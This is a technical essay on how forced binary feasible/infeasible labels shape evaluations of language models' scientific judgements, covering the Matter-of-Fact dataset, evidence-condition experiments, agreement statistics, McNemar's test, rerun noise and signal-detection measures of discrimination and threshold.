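# Forced binary labels in evaluating language models' judgements

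## What a feasible or infeasible label records

Researchers test language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with recorded answers. Many benchmarks allow only two answers. The model reads a statement and labels it true or false, supported or refuted, or, if it describes a scientific result, feasible or infeasible. Evaluators like this format because two answers are easy to score and to compare across test conditions. But an expert reading the same statement would often reply "probably" or "it depends".

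*Experiments or Outcomes?* (Mohammadi, Gaur and Ferraro, 2026) uses the claim "Drinking one extra glass of water per day reduces blood pressure" as the opening example for an experiment on how evidence changes a model's answers, and pairs it with a Japanese trial. In the trial, reported in *Effect of Increased Daily Water Intake and Hydration on Health* (Nakamura, Watanabe and colleagues, 2020), 28 adults drank two extra 550 mL bottles of water a day for twelve weeks, while 27 others kept to their usual habits. Systolic pressure, the higher number in a reading, fell from 123.8 to 117.4 mm Hg in the group that drank more. Diastolic pressure, the lower number, did not change significantly.

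That result partly supports the claim. Two bottles hold about four and a half eight-ounce glasses, and even the measured rise in fluid intake, 656 mL a day, is nearly three glasses. The trial's main outcome, fasting blood sugar, did not change. Blood pressure was one of dozens of secondary measurements, and with that many, some will change by chance. Some of the authors worked for Suntory, and the participants drank its bottled water.

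Other trials have had different results. *Outcomes in Randomized Clinical Trials Testing Changes in Daily Water Intake* (Hakam, Guzman Fuentes and colleagues, 2024) reviews 18 trials. In one, 20 healthy people drank an extra 30 mL per kilogram of body weight each day (about two litres for someone of 70 kg), and their average daytime blood pressure rose from 89.0 to 91.4 mm Hg. In another, researchers advised older men to drink an extra 1.5 litres. The estimated effect was a fall of 2.4 mm Hg in systolic pressure, with a confidence interval from a fall of 8.0 to a rise of 3.2. A large Chinese cohort study, *Association between plain water intake and risk of hypertension*, links drinking six to eight cups a day with a lower risk of high blood pressure, but people who choose to drink that much may differ from others in many ways, and neither this study nor the trials above tested one extra glass.

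An evaluator who wants this claim in a benchmark has to choose a reference label, which is the recorded answer used to score the model, and a response format, which is the set of answers a model or human rater may give. Either can be binary or graded, regardless of the other. For example, the dataset can record "feasible" while the model answers "70% likely", or record an expert's rating on a five-level scale while the model answers yes or no. In a paper, "binary labels" may refer to the reference labels, the response format, or both.

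A forced-choice format requires exactly one option, even when several or none seem right. Mohammadi and colleagues explicitly instruct the model to pick the "best-supported label" when evidence is insufficient or conflicting, and to mention the uncertainty in its explanation. Accuracy counts only the label, so the score doesn't reflect that uncertainty. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, compare forced choice with a format in which raters mark every option they find reasonable. A yes-or-no question then has three possible replies (yes, no, or both), which forced choice reduces to two. The forced label doesn't show whether a rater who chose yes would also have accepted no.

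### Four reasons for hesitating

The water claim has several problems, which are worth separating because a remedy for one may not fix another.

The plainest case is too little evidence. Nobody in these trials drank just one more glass. *AVeriTeC* (2023), a dataset of real-world claims with evidence from the web, labels such cases "not enough evidence". *Biomedical Evidence Conflicts* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar category when the available abstracts deal only with a related question. In one example, the question is how sodium affects the hormone prolactin, but the abstracts cover how prolactin affects sodium. A trial of 1.1 litres is related to the one-glass claim in much the same way.

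Evidence can also be plentiful but contradictory. *AVeriTeC* has a separate label for this case, which also covers cherry-picked facts. *Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?* (2026) reserves the verdict "uncertain" for cases where relevant evidence exists but does not settle the claim, and warns that systems limited to "support" and "refute" risk systematically misclassifying such claims.

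Some contradictions disappear once an unstated condition is made explicit. *BioDivergence* (Hossain, Jennifer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a cut-off concentration for deciding whether a bacterium resists the antibiotic colistin. One claim is that the cut-off works for samples from Greek intensive care units, and another is that it misclassifies 30% of resistant samples in a Thai study. Both can be right, because the strains and laboratory methods differ. In the water example, the obvious condition is dose. If the claim had been "drinking more water lowers blood pressure", the answer might be yes for a litre and no for a glass. Even the one-glass version doesn't specify how much the person already drinks or whether a fall in systolic pressure alone would count.

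Finally, experts can interpret the same evidence in the same way and still reach different conclusions. For this reason, Costello, Mayfield and colleagues (2026) treat feasibility as an opinion in *SFBench*, a benchmark of materials-science claims written and rated by specialists. But some apparent disagreement comes from the forced choice itself. Guerdan and colleagues distinguish this effect from real differences in interpretation and from lapses of attention. If two doctors each give the water claim even odds and pick a label at random, they will give opposite labels half the time, and the dataset will then show a dispute between doctors who agree.

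People, at least, can apply these distinctions. In a study by Zhang and colleagues, two reviewers checked 5,000 proposed classifications and agreed in about 88% of cases on whether the category was correct, though confirming a proposal is easier than choosing a category from scratch. The eight language models in the same study did worse, classing 34.9% of the unreconciled conflicts as differences that study conditions could explain.

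### Three definitions of feasibility

Even an expert who is sure of the evidence has to know what "feasible" means, and the three main projects define it differently, even though all of them drew on money from the same programme, *SciFy* (Scientific Feasibility). It is run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, which wants software that can assess whether a claimed technical capability is realistic. The programme lasts 32 months, with rounds on materials science, AI and quantum computing. Its manager, Erica Briscoe, describes feasibility as "a bit of judgment and a bit of art" in Scientific American's *DARPA's AI is built to call BS on wild weapons claims* (2026). In the same article, a member of one competing team recalled that experts changed 19% of their assessments in the materials round after seeing the AI's analysis, which suggests that experts' ratings depend a good deal on what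 they have just read.

In *MATTER-OF-FACT* (Jansen, Hassan and Wang, 2025), a claim is feasible if it states a result that a particular paper reports, and infeasible if it is a false counterpart to such a result. Mohammadi and colleagues judge feasibility by whether a claim is consistent with established knowledge and whether experiments could support or refute it. For Costello and colleagues, a claim is feasible if a sufficiently skilled team with appropriate resources could achieve it using current science and technology. This label can change as technology improves, so they require a date for every assessment.

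One claim in Matter-of-Fact is that substituting a little germanium into the compound LaRu₃Si₂ raises the temperature at which it becomes superconducting from 6.6 to 7.1 kelvin. In the source paper, researchers made a series of such samples and found no increase.

- Under the definition of Jansen and colleagues the claim is infeasible, because it contradicts the paper.
- Someone applying the definition of Mohammadi and colleagues before the paper appeared could well have answered "feasible". A shift of half a kelvin breaks no general principle of superconductivity, and a laboratory can test it by making the sample and cooling it.
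- Under the SFBench definition, an expert at that date would have had to estimate whether a good team could produce the effect, and might reasonably have stayed in the middle. With the paper in hand, the same expert would lean heavily towards infeasible.

Surprising discoveries create the opposite mismatch. A claim is labelled feasible because the paper reports the result, even though it contradicts what most specialists previously believed. This mismatch affects the work of Mohammadi and colleagues, who state their own definition but take reference labels from Matter-of-Fact. A model that reasonably applied their definition to the germanium claim, without additional evidence, could be marked wrong.

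### How Matter-of-Fact got its labels

Nobody knows the outcome of an experiment that hasn't been run, so a dataset of open hypotheses would have no answers. Jansen and colleagues therefore took existing results and asked models to predict them from earlier knowledge.

1. They collected about 24,000 materials-science and superconductivity preprints submitted since January 2022. Filters for licence, file format and length left 4,200, from which they sampled 500, split equally between superconductors, semiconductors, batteries and aerospace materials.
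2. A language model read the full text of each paper and wrote matched pairs of claims, one true and one clearly false or infeasible, with supporting evidence and an explanation. Each claim had to make sense without the paper. The false ones had to avoid giveaways such as "does not", and a mere absence of evidence was not enough to make a claim false.
3. The team sorted the claims by year into training, validation and test sets, and kept equal numbers of true and false claims in each, so that guessing scores 50%. About 8,400 claims survived, or roughly 17 per paper.
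4. Every claim received a knowledge cut-off date, the date of its source paper. For a claim from a paper of March 2024, the literature search could return only papers from February 2024 or earlier.
5. One expert with a graduate degree in materials science checked 100 test claims against their source papers, without seeing the recorded labels. The expert agreed with the dataset on 93%. After reading the model's labels and explanations and reconsidering the disputed cases, the expert agreed on 99%.

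The team also reports the first-pass agreement as a Cohen's kappa of 0.86. Kappa corrects for the agreement that two raters would reach by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Half the labels in the dataset are "feasible", so someone who labelled claims without looking at them would match about half. That gives a kappa of (0.93 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.86. Kappa adds little to the raw percentage in a balanced set, but it is more useful when one label dominates. If two raters each call 90% of claims feasible, they will agree on 82% by chance alone (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), and 93% agreement would give a kappa of only 0.61. When Hossain and colleagues compared the labels from one family of language models with those from another, the two matched on 64% of items, but kappa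 was 0.20.

### What such a label certifies

The check by Jansen and colleagues is decent evidence that a label matches its source paper. With only 100 claims, the true first-pass agreement rate could be anywhere from about 86% to 97% because of sampling error. The 99% figure deserves less weight because the expert had seen the answers by then. However, the team notes that most of the early errors came from the expert missing evidence deep in a paper. Model results also suggest that the labels match their papers. Given the source paper, OpenAI's o4-mini matched 96% of the labels, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 matched all of those in a smaller subset.

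Costello and colleagues object that language models made all the judgements in the dataset, and that the person who validated 100 of them was a generalist in the subfields. This objection seems overstated if it is about matching claims to papers, which mostly takes careful reading. It is much stronger if the label is meant to record feasibility in Costello and colleagues' sense, because a generalist consulting one paper can't judge what the best teams in the world could achieve.

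The check also doesn't establish that anyone could have worked out the answer in advance. Jansen and colleagues write that expert verification suggests nearly all the claims are solvable, but their expert had the source paper, and the models taking the feasibility test did not. Without it, the best model they tried in 2025 scored 72%. Some of the remaining 28 points must reflect weak models, and some must reflect results that nobody could have predicted by reading. The labels give no way to separate the two, and the team accepts that 100% is probably out of reach because many claims need an experiment.

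The recorded answer also doesn't show how strong the paper was or what other papers found. Suppose the same procedure were applied to the water trials. A model could write "drinking more water lowers blood pressure" as the true claim in a pair based on the paper by Nakamura and colleagues, and as the false claim in a pair based on the paper on the 20 healthy volunteers whose daytime pressure rose. An expert checking each label against its own source would approve both.

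## Comparing evidence conditions with two fixed labels

Labels with these limits can still be used to compare one model's scores with different evidence. If the claims, the reference labels and the two permitted answers stay the same and only the evidence changes, an evaluator can learn something about the evidence from a rise in score from 60% to 70%, even though nobody knows the best possible score. Mohammadi and colleagues use Matter-of-Fact in this way, and their paper provides the strongest case for keeping the labels binary.

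### Four evidence conditions

For each claim, a language model read the source paper and extracted up to ten experiments (what the researchers tested and measured) and up to five outcomes (what they found). The team did this once per claim and gave the same extracts to every model under test. An evidence condition is the information that accompanies a claim in a given run, and the experiment has four:

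- the claim alone, which leaves the model with whatever it learned in training
- the claim with the experiments
- the claim with the outcomes
- the claim with both

For the germanium claim, the extracted experiments are a series of samples and measurements of their resistivity, magnetisation and specific heat. The extracted outcome is that the superconducting temperature did not rise. A model given only the experiments must still predict the result.

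The team also tested incomplete evidence by showing a random half of the experiments, the outcomes or both, so each kind of evidence appears at three levels: 0% (the claim alone), 50% and 100%. The team tested five models: GPT-5.1, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast. All five have newer successors, so the results are more useful as an example of method than as a guide to current models. Each model judged 615 claims in five runs, at a temperature of 0.1, a setting that makes a model choose its most likely wording almost every time. The team used a short, fixed prompt with no added reasoning steps or checks so that it could attribute differences to the evidence.

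A second dataset, REASONS, contains scientific statements that the cited literature supports. The right answer there is always "feasible".

### Scores and results

The team scored the labels in three ways. TP is the number of feasible claims that a model labels feasible, TN is the number of infeasible claims it labels infeasible, FP is the number of infeasible claims it labels feasible, and FN is the number of feasible claims it labels infeasible.

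accuracy = (TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP + FN)

F1 for "feasible" = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

Accuracy is the share of correct labels. The F1 score for a label is high only if the model finds most of the claims that deserve the label and rarely gives it to others. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for "feasible" and "infeasible". The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is the correlation between the model's labels and the reference labels. It is 1 for a perfect match, 0 for no relation and −1 for a complete reversal. A model that labels every claim feasible in a balanced dataset gets an accuracy of 0.50, a macro-F1 of 0.33 and, by convention, an MCC of 0.

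Macro-F1 can mislead when one label never occurs. Given only the claim, GPT-5.1 judged 84% of the REASONS statements correctly, but its macro-F1 was only 0.46. None of the statements were labelled "infeasible", so its F1 score for that label had to be zero.

On Matter-of-Fact, the two OpenAI models had these means and standard deviations over five runs:

| Evidence shown | GPT-5.1 accuracy | GPT-5.1 macro-F1 | GPT-5.1 MCC | GPT-4o accuracy | GPT-4o macro-F1 | GPT-4o MCC |
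|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim alone | 0.68 ± 0.03 | 0.67 ± 0.03 | 0.42 ± 0.05 | 0.60 ± 0.04 | 0.55 ± 0.04 | 0.32 ± 0.02 |
| Half the experiments | 0.67 ± 0.04 | 0.65 ± 0.04 | 0.41 ± 0.06 | 0.52 ± 0.04 | 0.44 ± 0.04 | 0.25 ± 0.04 |
| Half the outcomes | 0.67 ± 0.05 | 0.67 ± 0.05 | 0.35 ± 0.10 | 0.61 ± 0.03 | 0.64 ± 0.03 | 0.26 ± 0.05 |
| Half of both | 0.65 ± 0.05 | 0.67 ± 0.05 | 0.32 ± 0.09 | 0.61 ± 0.04 | 0.63 ± 0.03 | 0.25 ± 0.07 |
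| All experiments | 0.70 ± 0.05 | 0.69 ± 0.05 | 0.44 ± 0.08 | 0.55 ± 0.04 | 0.47 ± 0.03 | 0.26 ± 0.03 |
| All outcomes | 0.66 ± 0.04 | 0.66 ± 0.04 | 0.33 ± 0.07 | 0.64 ± 0.04 | 0.64 ± 0.04 | 0.30 ± 0.07 |
| All of both | 0.66 ± 0.03 | 0.66 ± 0.03 | 0.33 ± 0.06 | 0.64 ± 0.03 | 0.64 ± 0.03 | 0.30 ± 0.06 |

GPT-5.1's accuracy and macro-F1 never differed from their claim-alone values by more than the standard deviations. Its MCC did, falling by 0.09 with all the outcomes or with all the experiments and outcomes, and by 0.10 with half of each. When GPT-4o saw experiments without outcomes, all three of its scores fell by more than the standard deviations. Outcomes raised its macro-F1 by 0.09, but the four-point rise in its accuracy only equalled the standard deviation, and its MCC did not rise.

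Mohammadi and colleagues conclude that experiment descriptions can make judgements worse, and the results for every model except GPT-5.1 support this. With all the experiments and no outcomes, accuracy fell by 14 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 7 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 8 for Grok.

Their other main conclusion, that outcomes tend to improve accuracy, has much weaker support on Matter-of-Fact. Full outcomes raised accuracy by one to four points for three models and lowered it slightly for two, while MCC fell for all five. At a given accuracy in a balanced set, MCC is lowest when a model uses the two labels equally often, so part of the fall may come from a change in how readily the models answer "feasible". Outcomes helped three models by 8 to 14 points on REASONS, but a model gains there just by answering "feasible" more often.

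When given all the outcomes, the five models scored between 64% and 66%. That is low for models reading results from the paper behind the label, and far below the 96% that Jansen and colleagues measured for o4-mini with the full paper. One likely reason is that five short summaries often leave out the detail needed to judge a claim. Mohammadi and colleagues checked a sample of extracts by hand and published five examples that all cover the main evidence, but they give no overall error rate.

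The standard deviations are also larger than they should be. If a model answered each of 615 fixed claims by tossing a coin, the standard deviation of its accuracy across runs would be √(0.25/615), or about 0.02. When the model is given only the claim, there is no evidence to sample, so at a temperature of 0.1 its accuracy should vary much less than that. But the reported standard deviations for this condition are 0.03 and 0.04. Five separate batches of 123 claims would produce roughly 0.04, but the paper describes five runs over the same 615 claims and doesn't explain the discrepancy.

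Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates prediction noise, which comes from a model answering the same question differently, from data noise, which comes from the choice of questions in the benchmark. Repeated runs on the same questions measure only prediction noise. Even if the figures are correct, a small spread between runs therefore doesn't show that the result would hold for another 615 claims.

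### The argument for two labels

Mohammadi and colleagues call their design diagnostic and say that it is not a complete model of scientific judgement. Their reasons for using binary labels come down to four premises:

1. To measure the effect of evidence, an evaluator must keep the task fixed while the evidence varies.
2. Categories such as "uncertain" or "conditionally feasible" would add variation that is hard to separate from the effect of the evidence.
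3. With two fixed labels, a label change is an unambiguous sign of evidence sensitivity, meaning that the model's judgement moved with the evidence.
4. The datasets contain no richer annotations.

Keeping the task fixed requires fixed wording. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery*, a 2026 study of astronomy questions, used a language model as a judge and, in one test, replaced its label names with neutral codes while keeping every definition. The kappa between the judge's answers with the original names and its answers with the codes was only 0.57 on one judging task and 0.55 on the other. An evaluator who renamed a label between evidence conditions could therefore mistake the effect of the new name for an effect of the evidence.

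The meaning of the task is harder to keep fixed. The published prompt for the fullest condition contains an instruction to base the decision on the evidence provided and to add no other results. With the claim alone, there is no evidence, so the model has to predict a result instead of checking a summary, and some labels may change for that reason. An extra condition with experiments from an unrelated paper would help show how much the mere presence of scientific text matters. The claim-alone condition also needs models whose training data didn't include the result. The team filtered claims by the models' knowledge cut-off dates where these were available, though some results may have circulated earlier.

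The objection to extra categories is partly about complexity. An answer can change in two ways with two labels, six with three and twenty with five. More options can also make answers less stable. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) found that rewording an instruction disturbed ratings on a five-point scale about three times as much as yes-or-no answers about facts. But if an evaluator offered "uncertain" in every condition, the task would be just as fixed as with two labels. Complexity and instability are good reasons to start with a binary test, but they would rule out a richer one only if nobody could measure the added variation separately.

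For a change of label to be "unambiguous", three further conditions must hold, and a two-answer format guarantees none of them. The label would have stayed the same in a second run without new evidence. The content of the evidence, not its length or format, must have caused the change. And the model must have reassessed this particular claim, since a general shift in its threshold for saying "feasible" would also change labels.

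The paper also doesn't count label changes, although its argument is about them. It reports average scores for each condition, and accuracy can stay at 66% while a hundred labels change, if fifty become right and fifty become wrong.

As for the missing annotations, the premise is true of both datasets, but it restricts only the reference labels and not the response format.

### Counting changes in each direction

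An evaluator can compare a model's answers to each claim across evidence conditions. In an invented example, a model judges 600 claims, half of them feasible, first seeing each claim alone and then seeing it with outcomes.

| Reference label | Right both times | Wrong both times | Wrong, then right | Right, then wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feasible | 172 | 64 | 50 | 14 |
| Infeasible | 170 | 74 | 22 | 34 |
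| Total | 342 | 138 | 72 | 48 |

Accuracy rises from 65% (390 of 600) to 69% (414 of 600). Behind this gain of 24 correct answers are 120 changed labels.

McNemar's test asks whether those changes are more lopsided than chance would explain. If the evidence had no effect on accuracy, a changed label would be as likely to go from right to wrong as from wrong to right, so the 120 changes should behave like 120 coin tosses. The 480 unchanged claims drop out, because they contain no information about a difference between the conditions. With b and c for the numbers of changes in each direction, *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) uses this version of the test, which includes a small correction for working with whole numbers:

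χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

Here the statistic is (24 − 1)² / 120 = 4.41, which gives a p-value of about 0.036. If the accuracy gain were due to chance, an imbalance at least this large would occur in roughly 4% of such experiments. A test that ignored the pairing and treated the two conditions as separate sets of 600 claims would give a p-value of about 0.14 from the same accuracies.

When there are few changes, or the result is close to the cut-off, an exact calculation from the coin-toss probabilities is safer. In one example from *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026), two models differ by 0.46 points on about 10,000 questions. The p-value is 0.049 with the χ² version and 0.054 with the exact version, so only the χ² result is below the usual threshold of 0.05.

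The evaluator should also count how many answers changed to each label. In the invented example, 84 answers changed to "feasible" (50 correctly and 34 wrongly) and 36 changed to "infeasible". The same formula applied to 84 and 36 gives 18.4, a far stronger result than for accuracy. The outcomes mainly made this model choose "feasible" more often, which could mean that its threshold moved.

Pairing also makes it possible to plan the size of a test. From the formula Kotawala uses, the number of claims needed for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the 0.05 level is approximately:

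N = 7.85 × (share of labels that change) / (difference in accuracy)²

If 20% of labels change, reliably detecting a four-point difference takes about 980 claims. With 615 claims and one run per condition, the test could reliably detect only differences of about five points or more. The accuracy gains that Mohammadi and colleagues found from full outcomes on Matter-of-Fact were all smaller than that. Even so, Kotawala found that across 40 comparisons from a public leaderboard, a paired test typically needed less than half as many questions as an unpaired one.

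Averaging several runs lets a paired test detect smaller differences. Wang estimates that on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models must typically differ by 11 points for an unpaired test to find a significant difference. Pairing reduces this to 8 points, and also averaging many answers per problem reduces it to between 2 and 4. But five runs of 615 claims are not 3,075 independent claims, so an evaluator should first combine the runs for each claim. The evaluator can take the majority label and apply McNemar's test, or average the answers and compare the averages claim by claim.

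Claims from the same paper aren't independent either. Matter-of-Fact has about 17 claims per paper, in matched pairs, and if a paper is unusually easy to predict, many of its claims will be easy too. McNemar's test ignores this, so the evaluator should also compute a confidence interval by repeatedly resampling whole papers. This kind of adjustment can change which differences look reliable. Among the top ten models on one leaderboard, Kotawala found that four of the nine gaps between neighbours were too small for the benchmark to resolve reliably. After accounting for dependence between questions on the same subject, the number rose to six.

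The experiment by Mohammadi and colleagues allows 30 comparisons, because each of five models has six evidence settings to compare with the claim alone. At the 0.05 level, 30 tests would produce one or two significant results on average even if evidence had no effect. *FutureBench* (2026), which measures how often models adopt false answers, handles a similar problem by naming one comparison as its primary test and treating the others as exploratory. It also reports the counts in each direction and uses the exact version of McNemar's test.

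### How many labels change by chance

McNemar's test can show that evidence improved accuracy on balance, but not how many of the 120 label changes the evidence caused. Some labels would have changed anyway, and the evaluator can estimate how many by running the same condition twice.

In *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review*, Figalová, Huestegge and Böckler-Raettig (2026) asked GPT-5.4 to decide which of 1,131 titles and abstracts to keep for a review of research on eye gaze, then repeated the procedure with the same instructions and files. The decision changed for 94 records, or 8.3%. The model kept 39 of these only in the first run and 55 only in the second, an imbalance that chance could plausibly produce (McNemar's test, p ≈ 0.12).

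The average scores showed almost no sign of this. The two runs found 82.6% and 82.9% of the studies that the researchers later judged eligible, yet 29 of these studies appeared in only one run. The rate may be high for a feasibility test, because the team used ChatGPT's ordinary web interface at default settings and submitted about 100 records per conversation. The researchers merged four possible decisions into two, so the rate excludes changes within each pair.

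Models usually change fewer answers between runs at lower temperatures, but rarely none. Bellibatlu and colleagues had 25 models judge 250 factual statements twice with the same prompt, nearly always at temperature zero. The median model repeated 99% of its answers. The least consistent model repeated 85%, but it often gave unreadable answers, which the benchmark counts as disagreement. None of the models came from OpenAI. In *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery*, a judge at temperature zero repeated between 93% and 97% of its labels.

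An evaluator running a careful test can therefore reasonably expect a chance rate between 1% and 8%. On 615 claims, between 6 and about 50 labels would change with no change in the evidence. This range is too wide for an evaluator to use a figure from another study, since the rate depends on the model, the settings and how many claims are borderline.

The rerun rate has a simple connection with evidence sensitivity. Suppose a model would call a particular claim feasible with probability p in one condition and q in another. If its runs are independent, the chance of getting different labels is:

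- p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) for one run of each condition
- 2p(1 − p) for two runs of the first condition
- 2q(1 − q) for two runs of the second

Subtracting the average of the two rerun disagreement rates from the disagreement rate between conditions leaves (p − q)². For example, if evidence lowers the probability of "feasible" from 0.9 to 0.6, the labels differ between conditions 42% of the time and between reruns 33% of the time on average. The difference of 0.09 is the square of the 0.3 shift. Bellibatlu and colleagues use a similar subtraction to isolate the effect of rewording a prompt, and they don't interpret results for models that repeat fewer than 90% of their own answers.

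In the invented experiment, 120 labels (20%) changed between conditions. If 8% changed when each condition was rerun, about 48 changes would be expected from chance, leaving an excess of 72. The evaluator still wouldn't know which claims make up the excess, because a changed label looks the same whatever caused it.

Identifying them takes more runs per claim. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) asked two OpenAI models to choose the better of two answers, 50 times for each of 29 questions. On average, a majority vote needed 11 runs to have a 95% chance of matching the verdict from all 50. Most feasibility claims probably need fewer, since the study's paired answers were deliberately close in quality and the temperature was 1. A claim on which the model is almost evenly split may need more.

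## Telling better discrimination from a moved threshold

Repeated runs can show that new evidence changed a label, but not why. Suppose a model reliably labels the germanium claim feasible when given the claim alone, and infeasible when also given the outcomes. The model may be responding to the result that contradicts the claim. Or it may answer "infeasible" more readily whenever a prompt contains many measurements, in which case the label on a borderline claim will change whatever the measurements are.

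A model that uses the results should reject the claims they contradict and keep accepting the ones they support, while a model that has only become stricter will reject more of both. An evaluator can tell which has happened by measuring how often the model answers "feasible" to feasible claims and, separately, to infeasible ones.

### Discrimination and threshold

Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study perceptual decisions under uncertainty, turns those two counts into two quantities. For feasibility, it treats the model as if it finds some amount of support for a claim and answers "feasible" when that amount exceeds a threshold. Feasible claims have more support on average than infeasible ones, but the two groups overlap, so any threshold produces errors. Cacioli (2026) stresses in *LLMs as Signal Detectors* that this is a way to break down scores, not an account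 of how a language model works inside.

Discrimination (d′) is the difference between the average support for feasible claims and for infeasible ones, divided by the spread within each group. The threshold (c) is the level of support above which a model answers "feasible", measured from the midpoint between the two averages. Many papers call d′ "sensitivity" and c the "criterion" or "response bias".

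With "feasible" as the positive answer, the hit rate H is the share of feasible claims that the model labels feasible. The false-alarm rate FA is the share of infeasible claims that it labels feasible. Then:

d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(FA)]

The function z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. A model that answers "feasible" to 84% of feasible claims and 16% of infeasible ones has a d′ of about 2 and a c of 0. A stricter model might answer "feasible" to only 50% and 2%. Its d′ is also about 2, but its c is about 1, and its accuracy on a balanced set is 74% instead of 84%. For this reason, *How to measure metacognition* calls the percentage of correct answers "contaminated" by bias.

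A positive c means the model is biased against answering "feasible", and a negative c means it is biased towards it. A d′ of zero means its answers don't separate the groups. A negative d′ means its answers tend to be the wrong way round, which a change of threshold can't cause. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) reports cases of negative d′ when language models judged whether people or AI systems had written a set of German texts.

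### Recalculating the Matter-of-Fact results

Jansen and colleagues report accuracy separately for feasible and infeasible claims, which is enough to calculate d′ and c. They don't report either measure, so the last two columns below are new calculations from their rounded figures. The false-alarm rate is 1 minus the accuracy on infeasible claims. The examples are 20 solved claims in the prompt, and the set-ups with retrieved papers also include these examples.

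| Model and set-up | Accuracy on feasible claims | Accuracy on infeasible claims | Overall accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, no examples | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.70 | 1.09 | −0.26 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, examples | 0.87 | 0.56 | 0.72 | 1.28 | −0.49 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, retrieved papers | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 1.10 | +0.19 |
| GPT-4o-mini, no examples | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.97 | −0.74 |
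| GPT-4o-mini, examples | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.88 | +0.24 |
| GPT-4o-mini, retrieved papers | 0.82 | 0.55 | 0.68 | 1.04 | −0.39 |
| o4-mini, no examples | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.41 | −0.10 |
| o4-mini, examples | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 1.08 | −0.01 |
| o4-mini, retrieved papers | 0.60 | 0.82 | 0.71 | 1.17 | +0.33 |

Retrieved papers cut Claude Sonnet 3.7's hit rate from 0.87 to 0.64 and its false-alarm rate from 0.44 to 0.23, but its accuracy barely changed, so an evaluator looking only at accuracy would miss the effect. At least 23% of feasible claims and 21% of infeasible claims must have changed label, which together make up at least 22% of the 4,400 test claims, or roughly 970. The real number is probably higher, because changes in opposite directions within a group cancel out.

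Almost all of this net change comes from the threshold. If c had moved from −0.49 to +0.19 while d′ stayed at 1.28, about 22 labels in 100 would have changed. If d′ had fallen to 1.10 while c stayed at −0.49, only about 3 in 100 would have changed. Mohammadi and colleagues treat a label change as an "unambiguous signal" of evidence sensitivity. Here it could be one only in the weak sense that the model responded to being given papers.

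Under the theory, a stricter threshold is indistinguishable from evidence that lowers the support for every claim by the same amount. The evidence could well have done this here, because the search returned only papers older than the source paper, and these rarely confirm a result that nobody had yet obtained. If a model counted missing confirmation against a claim, the search would lower its support for any new claim, true or false.

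GPT-4o-mini is a more extreme case. The 20 examples raised its accuracy by one point, from 0.65 to 0.66, while its c moved from −0.74 to +0.24 and at least 33% of its labels changed. Its d′ fell slightly, from 0.97 to 0.88, so accuracy and d′ rank the two set-ups in opposite orders. On a balanced set, the best accuracy a model can reach by moving its threshold is the area under the standard normal curve below d′/2, which is 69% for GPT-4o-mini without examples and 67% with them.

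One possible reason is that half of the 20 examples were false claims, and the model may have used that proportion as a guide to how many "infeasible" answers to give. Laubrock found a similar effect in the authorship experiments. When told how common AI-written texts were, most post-trained models (those trained further to turn a raw model into an assistant) adjusted their answers by more than the stated rate justified.

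For o4-mini, by contrast, the examples improved discrimination. Accuracy rose by 13 points, d′ rose from 0.41 to 1.08, and the threshold, c, barely moved.

Compared with examples alone, retrieved papers made Claude and o4-mini stricter but GPT-4o-mini more lenient. An evaluator therefore can't assume that evidence makes models more cautious and apply the same correction to all of them.

With about 2,200 claims in each class, the standard error of a difference in d′ is about 0.06 if we ignore the dependence between claims from the same paper. Claude's fall of 0.18 is three times that standard error, while GPT-4o-mini's fall of 0.10 could easily be chance. The threshold shifts are more than 20 times their standard errors.

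### When accuracy and MCC disagree

Mohammadi and colleagues don't publish the two error rates, but one clue is that full outcomes lowered MCC even for the models whose accuracy rose.

*Mind your prevalence!* gives a formula for MCC in terms of a test's two accuracy rates and the share of positive cases. When half the claims are feasible, it simplifies to:

MCC = (H − FA) / (2√[q(1 − q)])

Here q is the share of all claims that the model labels feasible. Accuracy in a balanced set is ½ + ½(H − FA), so it depends only on the numerator of MCC. The denominator is largest when the model uses both labels equally often, so if a model evens out its answers, MCC can fall even though accuracy rises.

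The formula can also be used to calculate q from accuracy and MCC. With the claim alone, GPT-4o's accuracy was 0.60, so H − FA was 0.20. Its MCC was 0.32, which implies that one label made up 89% of its answers. With outcomes, H − FA rose to 0.28 and the more common label's share fell to 68%. MCC fell to 0.30 because the numerator grew by 40% while the denominator grew by 49%.

The last two columns of the next table are again new calculations that assume a balanced set. Each entry gives the value for the claim alone, then the value for the claim with all outcomes.

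| Model | Accuracy | MCC | Share of the commoner label | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.68 → 0.66 | 0.42 → 0.33 | 76% → 62% | 1.3 → 0.9 |
| GPT-4o | 0.60 → 0.64 | 0.32 → 0.30 | 89% → 68% | 1.5 → 0.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.67 → 0.66 | 0.42 → 0.33 | 79% → 62% | 1.5 → 0.9 |
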